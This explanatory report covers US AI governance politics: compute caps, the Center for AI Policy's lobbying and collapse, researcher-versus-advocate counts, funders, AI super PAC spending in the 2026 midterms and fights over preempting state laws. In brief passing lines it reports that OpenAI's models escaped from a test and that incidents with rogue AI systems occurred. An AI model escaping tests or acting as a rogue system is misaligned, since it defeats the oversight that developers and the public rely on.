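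A cap on computing power limits a resource that researchers cannot easily replace. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on making its models more capable. Capping that share at 15% would remove more than three-quarters of the computing power used for this work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) nonetheless rate caps and deployment lags as close. A cap slows research at once, while a lag has longer-lasting benefits, and they would combine the two if politics allowed.

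Lifland stresses that the estimates for waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. All the figures in the table come from one group and depend on its view of takeoff. If research judgement is the bottleneck, as in ronbodkin's version, AI help matters less and delaying a model might slow progress even less. The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of days, since it follows from how much research each measure stops.

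*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the lead one American company has over another, which is rarely more than a few months. Six weeks is a large part of a three-month lead, so the delay can cut deeply into Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out what the company does with the time. If better security prevents the theft of the next model's weights, the pause will have been worth much more than the estimate suggests.

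## The Center for AI Policy and the dispute over research and advocacy

Forecasters can estimate how long a measure would delay dangerous AI, but the measure has no effect until somebody persuades a government or a company to adopt it. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small lobbying group in Washington, thinks the people most worried about AI have assigned far too few staff to this persuasion. CAIP ran short of money in 2025. In a series of essays published as it was closing, Green-Lowe argued that the field had more than three researchers for every advocate and that donors were partly to blame. He had a stake in this conclusion because it supported funding his own work, but few other people have tried to count who does which job.

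### Two years of lobbying Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) opened in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without the limits that apply to charities. At its launch, CAIP wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI" through a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware and have emergency powers to shut development down.

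Its staff turned these ideas into a model bill in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to suit Republicans better. In the second version, private auditors would examine the most advanced models, and a small federal office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. Groups that had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue. The bill did not include a pause in AI development, because congressional staff tended to respond to that idea with blank stares and end the meeting quickly.

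CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe says three offices accepted its edits to their draft AI bills. None of those bills passed, and he wouldn't name the offices because that would breach Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the edits mattered. The evidence of influence is slightly better for Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed. He later sent AI companies' chief executives a letter that echoed some of the wording of CAIP's questionnaire for candidates.

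CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. This may be the best evidence for Green-Lowe's view that too few people were lobbying, since the bill was cheap and fairly uncontroversial. A former CAIP employee wrote after the closure that nobody really knows what impact the group had. It had mainly been building relationships to use in a future crisis.

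### Why donors declined

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each employee but only one hour to raise the money for that person's annual salary. Then funding fell by more than half. By May 2025, CAIP had $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month.

Green-Lowe listed eight donors who had turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. The list may be partly wrong, because someone from Manifund, a website that channels donations to projects, commented on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that Manifund had not spoken with CAIP before and would gladly pass on at least $50,000 if CAIP raised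 that much there.

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, in an email that Green-Lowe later published. It thought well of CAIP's policy drafting but doubted its "political aptitudes". It judged CAIP's lobbying record to be better than it had first believed, but still not strong enough. It also set an especially high bar for lobbying groups, because gifts to them have less favourable tax treatment and money for them is scarce. Longview said only that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities it knew of in AI policy. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, though one of its managers later told Green-Lowe that CAIP seemed to be conflating unreliable AI with AI that could wipe out humanity. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason.

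Green-Lowe concluded that grantmakers were relying on intuition, and that most had a research background and favoured what they knew. He had spent five years helping counties use written scoring systems to award money for homelessness services, and he wanted AI donors to do the same. One grantmaker objected that advocates would try to raise their scores artificially, for instance by holding hundreds of worthless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of meetings. Quality is hard to score, however, because the only independent witness is a congressional aide, who has little reason to be candid with a lobbyist's donors.

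But Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so its refusal was probably a judgement on CAIP more than on lobbying. The former employee partly accepts this. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders said these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

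Small donors had to decide without knowing any of this. One commenter on *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* warned of adverse selection, because if all the well-informed funders had passed, they might have good reasons that they wouldn't publish, and whoever gave next would probably know less than they did. Others gave anyway, including one person who donated $10,000 and another who donated $30,000. The donations weren't enough, and CAIP had stopped operating by June 2025. Its staff left a package of internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

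Groups that worked in state capitals did better than CAIP. Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed three months after CAIP closed, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. CAIP had concentrated on Congress because Congress can override state laws and rarely repeals its own. That reasoning may still prove right if Congress overrides the state laws, but so far it has not passed a frontier AI law.

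### Counting researchers and advocates

To estimate the balance between the roles, Green-Lowe went through the websites of organisations working on American AI governance, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates:

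202.5 ÷ 55.75 ≈ **3.6 researchers per advocate**

He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety or recruitment, and anyone who opposed all AI governance. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI but does not focus on how to govern it.

Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names because some organisations prefer to keep a low profile and he thought a dispute over the list would distract from his argument. He offered to show it privately to people with a good reason to see it. Most readers therefore have to trust his sorting, including his snap judgements about who works on AI governance.

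Some researchers also brief officials. To account for this, Green-Lowe assumed that all of the roughly 200 researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. This subtracts the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers and adds the equivalent of only 10 full-time advocates, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or nearly 3 to 1. The table compares this with other adjustments.

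| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Green-Lowe gave it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI's 22 staff added as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| CAIP's ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Researchers advocate 10% of the time, half as effectively | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Researchers advocate 25% of the time, just as effectively | 152 | 106 | 1.4 |

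The last row is an illustration, not Green-Lowe's estimate. It is too generous for a university researcher, but perhaps not for a think tank employee who meets congressional staff every week. Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how people with the title "researcher" spend their time.

The count also misses many people who lobby on AI without belonging to the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a career guide, reports that child-safety advocates, artists and state officials joined AI safety groups in 2025 to defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Green-Lowe's figures include a lobbyist for a children's charity only if her biography mentions AI governance. But he also left out the other side's lobbyists, and Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024.

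### McAleese's larger total

Stephen McAleese, who has estimated the size of the AI safety field since 2022, estimated in 2025 that 49 organisations had about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical work. An earlier version of that estimate gave 489 at 45 organisations. Both figures are much larger than the combined total of 258 for Green-Lowe's two groups.

Much of the difference comes from scope. McAleese counted people worldwide and included public bodies such as the European AI Office (50 people) and Britain's AI Security Institute (25). He also included grantmakers and governance staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He used an AI search tool to help find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers intuitively from websites and LinkedIn. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre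 belonged in the count.

The ratio can't be determined from McAleese's figures, because he sorted organisations rather than jobs. In the earlier version, the organisations he classed as research have 161 staff and those he classed as advocacy have 79, or about 2 to 1. But another 223 people work at organisations he classed as governance, which include the research centre GovAI, several public bodies and the campaign group Encode. That version also omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the former CAIP employee says has the biggest team of any advocacy group in the field.

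Both counts by role are now more than a year old, and there seems to be no newer one. 80,000 Hours says several advocacy groups have been hiring or starting up.

### The argument from staffing ratios

In his main argument, which doesn't depend on the exact ratio, Green-Lowe ranks work by how many steps it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law is zero steps away, lobbying for it is one, drafting the bill is two, commenting on somebody else's proposal is three, and general theory is at least four. He thinks that perhaps 10% or 20% of the field should be drafting, that most should be lobbying, and that the field has little room for full-time commentators until it has many more lobbyists.

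His reason is that a researcher's value depends on how many advocates they support. Suppose a surveyor makes every builder on a site 1% more productive. With 1,000 builders, this is worth ten extra builders, but with two it is worth only a fiftieth of a builder, and the surveyor would add more by building. By the same reasoning, a researcher who supports 56 advocates has to make all of them about 1.8% more effective (1 ÷ 56) to be worth one more advocate. A very useful paper might do that, but it seems much less likely that the two-hundredth researcher does, especially if no lobbyist reads the work.

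In another of the essays, Green-Lowe puts the relationship as a product:

value ≈ quality of the ideas × power of the advocacy

This formula supports more research than his conclusion does. If quality and power each rise in proportion to the number of people working on them, the best division of the 258 people is half and half. Advocates should outnumber researchers only if research has diminishing returns. For example, if quality rises with the square root of the number of researchers, the best division is two advocates for each researcher. Diminishing returns are plausible in a field where many papers cover the same questions, but nobody has measured them.

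The surveyor example also assumes that everyone already knows what to build. A surveyor who discovers that the site floods every spring could change the plan. Research can likewise determine which measure is worth asking for, and if advocates ask for a harmful one, giving them more power does more damage. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, for example, a cap on computing power for capabilities research would gain far more time than postponing one training run. If that is even roughly right, no plausible amount of extra lobbying for the postponement could make up for choosing it over the cap.

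Compute thresholds support both sides of the dispute. Green-Lowe places arguments about where to set a threshold three steps from the goal, yet legislators could not have written one without earlier research. But RAND staff who dealt directly with the White House helped get that research into Biden's executive order. These cases justify having a few researchers work on questions that somebody is about to decide, but not three researchers for every advocate.

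It is also unclear how many researchers would make good advocates. Green-Lowe would accept months of retraining, as he would for a surveyor learning carpentry. But he writes that the best advocates are usually extroverts who quickly work out what strangers feel, and that these traits are uncommon among people who choose research. Open Philanthropy's doubts about CAIP's political aptitude suggest that some donors would prefer fewer but better advocates.

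### Replies from researchers and funders

Readers who defended research in response to the essays mostly argued that the field still lacks good enough answers. One worried about winning short-term victories with bad arguments, and thought that some of the most useful advocacy looks a lot like research because it makes specialists' ideas clear enough for others to criticise. Green-Lowe's own account of Congress gives their argument some support. It describes two congressional reports on AI that used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in footnotes, where they dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. Better evidence might answer that objection, but meetings with congressional aides don't.

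80,000 Hours warns that one badly run meeting may cause other groups to lose access or credibility with the same office. Even so, it largely sides with Green-Lowe, and quotes an unnamed expert who would rather "you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages". It also cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of their field relative to its importance.

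Michael Dickens, who reviewed 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, also found that advocacy aimed at getting policies carried out was neglected. In 2026 the head of another think tank argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that a list of cheap safety measures already exists but companies and governments are not using it. The writer declared an interest, since the think tank does this kind of work. When a sceptic doubted that existing best practices are sufficient, the think tank head conceded that they would not be enough for superintelligence and claimed only that they would reduce the risks from current and near-term systems. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because someone who mainly fears superintelligence can accept the claim and still want more research.

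Green-Lowe sent the five largest funders drafts of his criticism before publishing it. They corrected some facts but, by his account, did not resolve the main complaint. Before CAIP's crisis, Open Philanthropy had given a general reason for its funding choices. It was very unsure how large the risks were, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so it mostly paid for training people and producing basic knowledge. This approach makes sense if there is time for the knowledge to become useful, but less sense on short timelines, which is why the former CAIP employee accuses many funders of acting as if transformative AI were decades away.

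### Who pays for the work

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest of these funders. Green-Lowe estimated that it gives more than $100 million a year to AI governance alone. It recommends grants, and its main partner, Good Ventures, pays for them. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 other donors.

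Other money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Fund distributes grants for Jaan Tallinn and backed CAIP in earlier years, and the Institute received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Some groups combine philanthropy with company money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* cites EleutherAI, a research nonprofit that also works on policy. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI.

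Very little of this money pays for lobbying. The former CAIP employee thought that 1% to 15% of all spending on AI safety went to direct advocacy. Someone familiar with the funding gave the employee a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million out of roughly $800 million a year. These estimates are rough because many grants are private, and they predate most of the money that companies and their opponents put into the 2026 elections. The share is low partly because tax law bars many foundations from giving to lobbying groups.

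Because there are so few large donors, their preferences can decide what kinds of organisation exist. Good Ventures, for example, told Open Philanthropy that it did not see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI. Critics said that this discouraged people from starting such groups. Open Philanthropy replied that other donors had millions of dollars available for them, and that the shortage was of promising applicants, not money. But an unwelcoming reputation can reduce the number of applicants, so this reply doesn't fully answer the criticism.

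Open Philanthropy also pointed out that the groups it supports often disagree with it and with one another, and sometimes push for opposite policies. This is a good answer to the charge that it dictates what they say, but a weaker one to Green-Lowe's complaint about the kind of work donors choose to fund. A donor can shape a field by funding many more researchers than lobbyists without telling any of them what to write.

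Some critics also suspect a conflict of interest, because several large donors have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do. One commenter who raised this wasn't confident that it explained CAIP's difficulties, and the evidence is mixed. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, but he funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI down. Open Philanthropy says that groups it supports regularly propose rules that almost all the leading AI companies oppose.

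### Fellows inside government

Donors also fund policy fellowships, such as those of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that place people with knowledge of AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*, a short summary of a press investigation, reports that Open Philanthropy funded such a programme. Critics objected to its ties with OpenAI and Anthropic and to its focus on long-term existential risk over present harms. Ethics experts worried that fellows were drafting legislation. Supporters answered that fellows fill a gap in technical expertise.

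Some congressional offices do lack basic knowledge of AI. Green-Lowe met a member of Congress who didn't know that people cannot simply look inside a large language model and read how it works, and the director of a district office who asked for material explaining what a data centre is. But a fellow works as one of the office's own staff, so colleagues may forget that an outside donor is involved, even if the fellow never hears from the donor. An aide who meets a lobbyist, by contrast, knows that the visitor wants something and can ask who is paying.

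Fellows are also hard to place in Green-Lowe's two groups. He counted people with the title of fellow as researchers and left out government employees, but a fellow in a Senate office may spend the year writing bills, which is policy work. 80,000 Hours says that advocacy groups sometimes struggle to find good candidates because, unlike researchers, advocates have no established fellowship to train them. Some of the imbalance that Green-Lowe found may therefore begin with training, before anyone applies for a grant.

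## Election money and the fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, as the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The clause's supporters then looked for other ways to block the states, and some started spending on elections.

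### Federal attempts to block state laws

The House had voted for a moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank close to the Democrats, distinguishes this from preemption, in which federal law replaces state law. A moratorium only suspends the states' authority for a time, and Congress need not put anything in its place. Child-safety advocates, artists, state officials and AI safety groups campaigned against the clause, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, helped lead the effort in the Senate. The Senate vote shows that hardly any senator would defend a moratorium that came with no federal rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would vote on a national law that replaced the state ones.

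That November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected that states had to protect consumers while there were no federal rules, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. Hawley suggested that heavier industry lobbying had revived the idea.

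Congress had not acted, so President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of a federal broadband programme's money to any state whose AI rules were "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) follows the dispute through the next year. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission couldn't preempt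 state law either.

The order did not repeal any state law, but a state may change its law to avoid a fight. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notices to consumers. Colorado's legislature had already amended the law once, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes direct White House pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter against it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator. Illinois passed its frontier AI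 law in summer 2026 despite the order.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to take part. Their first draft, in June 2026, proposed preempting state laws for three years, and a safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

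They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, lists the bill's main duties as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. The bill covers companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, pointed out that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test that same week.

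In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still apply their general laws, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases and regulate those who deploy or use AI. But those three areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require of developers. California would therefore lose control of these areas, though it would get federal audits, which its own legislators had given up in 2025.

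Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the bill was better than the draft but objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. Congress has passed neither this bill nor a separate one from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

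### Three networks with money to spend

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote. It followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had raised a huge fund and used it to oppose candidates who wanted strict rules and reward allies in both parties. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, Gage reports. They want a single national law. They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

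Public First started a few months later to counter them. It wants binding rules on frontier developers and supports candidates from both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gifts from being used on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because the group could pay for its educational work with Anthropic's money and save other donors' money for campaigns.

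The third network consists of two populist groups that entered the general election late. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups object mainly to who controls AI. They want the industry's money to become a liability for any politician who takes it, and the Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. Spending trackers put them on the "pro-safety" side with Public First, even though Public First depends heavily on money from an AI company.

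Companies and their employees also clashed over this spending. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested. This was apparently a second donation, since the first still appears in federal records. The investor Ron Conway, another early donor, regretted donating, according to his spokesman. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

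### Gifts and reported spending

Published totals for AI money in these elections range from about $70 million to well over $180 million, mainly because they measure different things. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage, who uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer. That figure covers independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against particular federal candidates and reported to the Federal Election Commission. Public First, the populists and their allies, who wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million of it, about 60% more than the industry side's $27.9 million.

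Campaign Legal Center counted what AI companies, executives and investors had given by late September, which came to over $180 million. A gift counts on the day the donor makes it, even if the recipient never spends it on a candidate. The difference between the two totals is:

$180 million − $72.3 million ≈ **$108 million**

Anthropic's $40 million accounts for part of the gap, because Public First Action can't spend it on elections. Leading the Future's network still held another $34 million in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the news site The Intercept. That leaves at least $34 million for salaries, advertising about issues rather than candidates, state races and anything else. The true gap is probably larger, because the $72.3 million includes money from unions and other donors that Campaign Legal Center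 did not count.

The federal figures exclude state races, but Chenoweth (2026) reported in August, in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, that super PACs on both sides spent on those too. Some federal spending is also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Small differences between the totals mean little. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, slightly more than Gage's figure for the whole industry side three weeks later. The super PACs' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December, should resolve some of these discrepancies because they cover donations and spending up to 23 November.

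### Results by network

Most of the money went to the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million there, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. After Bores lost in June, both networks cut back sharply. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

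In the general election, Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races, and all of them lost. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent at least $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported the losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa.

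The Democrats Public First supported won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost. Public First called the overall results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The populists opposed candidates instead of supporting them, and all their targets lost. Press reports gave their record as 11 for 11, but that counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups had opposed him, so there were ten targets.

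### Whether the money decided the races

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. The table covers the candidates Gage names and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Republicans it supported | Democrats it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 won | 1 of 1 won |
| Public First | 1 of 5 won | 4 of 4 won |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, regardless of which network backed them. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Singer's loss suggests that the safety money was not decisive.

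The populists' perfect record is less impressive for the same reason, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans. Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any populist spending. The chance that all nine would lose is then:

0.8^9 ≈ **13%**

If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing, all nine would lose 39% of the time. Both figures are too low, because vulnerable candidates tend to lose together in a wave election. Tomorrow Together announced its $4 million campaign only three weeks before the vote, when polls already showed who was in trouble. The tenth target, Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is a better test because he lost in a good year for Democrats, so the wave can't explain his defeat. But it could have many other causes.

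Groups can also raise their win rate by choosing easy races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future did the same on a smaller scale, since its wins came almost entirely in safe seats.

Two expensive races suggest that heavy spending does not guarantee a win. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he beat Husted. That result also makes it hard for the populists to credit their own much smaller spending with Husted's defeat. Of the $21.3 million that the AI networks spent on the Bores race, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, which implies that about $13 million supported him, and he still lost. These figures leave out spending by the candidates'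 own campaigns and other groups.

Leading the Future gained little even from Bores's defeat. Micah Lasher, who beat him, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending had mainly drawn attention to AI. Supporting a candidate who is going to win anyway may earn some goodwill, but it evidently doesn't secure agreement. For example, Leading the Future gave $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

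A super PAC can influence legislators without winning many races if they fear it will spend against them next time. The crypto model was meant to work this way, and White argues that the losses have weakened it. A legislator who once worried about facing an $8 million campaign can now point to many candidates who won despite one side's spending against them, or lost despite its support. But fear is hard to observe, and Leading the Future ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent and says it will return in 2028.

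### Data centres and public opinion

Local votes on data centres give a clearer view of public opinion, because voters answered one question and no candidate's party was involved. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to Gage. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

People tend to organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong, so the true national balance is less lopsided than 40 to 1. But a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Both results concern the construction of data centres and its local effects, and a voter who objects to a higher electricity bill may have no view on safety frameworks or incident reports.

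Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll with more direct questions about AI, in which 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. This broad support doesn't settle the argument over preemption, because both networks can claim it. Leading the Future also says it wants national rules, and the poll had no question about whether states should be free to go further.

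In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined two subjects, and people who say an issue mattered to them may still have voted as they always do. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Hashim and Irwin nonetheless see public opinion as the main reason for Leading the Future's difficulties. They write that a series of incidents with rogue AI systems had made it impossible to defend blocking state laws without an equivalent federal standard. The timing fits their account, since the super PACs retreated from contested races after the summer's incidents and the loudest protests about data centres.

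### Rules that suit the donors

Campaign Legal Center objects to companies' election spending even when those companies ask for regulation, and it counts Anthropic's donations together with those of Brockman and Andreessen. It argues that when an industry's largest firms fund elections, they get the policies they paid for and everyone else's concerns are left out of the debate.

Leading the Future is easy to accuse of self-interest, because its donors would save money if states could not regulate them. Its backers reply that a single standard helps every American developer, including small ones, and that regulation protects established firms because they can best afford it. The second argument is aimed at Anthropic, which said it already followed the practices that SB 53 made compulsory. If so, the law costs Anthropic little but may cost some of its competitors a lot.

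Public First argues that catastrophic risks justify binding rules regardless of who funds the campaign. The state laws give this some support. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic and exempts most start-ups, so the laws are poorly suited to keeping small competitors out. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that suits it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after the bill's audit requirement, which would have burdened the company, was removed.

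Public First would also find it hard to oppose Anthropic if the two disagreed about a bill. The populists have less of this problem, though their donors have interests too. Teachers' unions, for example, have reasons to worry about AI in schools that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Campaign Legal Center's remedy applies to all of these groups: fuller disclosure, stricter rules on coordination with candidates and, eventually, limits on what companies and billionaires may spend.

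### Preemption since the elections

On 19 November, sixteen days after the vote, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. The Clean Air Act similarly sets a federal baseline and lets states go beyond it. In July Trahan had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard", which a floor would not provide.

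Election money probably had little to do with this change. Obernolte wanted preemption, and Trahan accepted it while Republicans controlled the House. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so she needs fewer Republican votes and has less reason to offer preemption. The super PACs' defeats may have made the change easier, but the new majority is enough to explain it.

A floor would also raise the question of who decides which law is more protective, which the old wording avoided. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them 72 hours, but the state's definition of an incident covered fewer events. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and a court might have to choose between them.

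Other Democrats want to move quickly. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) called for a plan on the first day and a possible select committee on AI. The office also asked for outside evaluation of models and rules to hold companies accountable, but didn't mention state laws. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, warn against repeating 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, ran much of the Senate's work on AI in private.

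*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the administration prefers light regulation and that the president can veto any stricter bill. In mid-November, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) put the Democrats at 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats can therefore stop Congress from blocking state laws but can't pass a strong federal law without Republican help.

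The elections have changed the bargaining over preemption but not the law. Trump's executive order still stands, and the Justice Department can keep suing states. No federal statute overrides the state laws on frontier AI, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

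## Public letters and the call to pace AI development

A public letter costs almost nothing, whereas an election campaign needs donors with millions of dollars. How much attention a letter gets depends on who signs it. Since 2023, four public statements have warned governments about the most advanced AI systems. Nonprofits organised the first three, but the fourth came from more than a thousand employees of the companies that build these systems.

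### Three statements from outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

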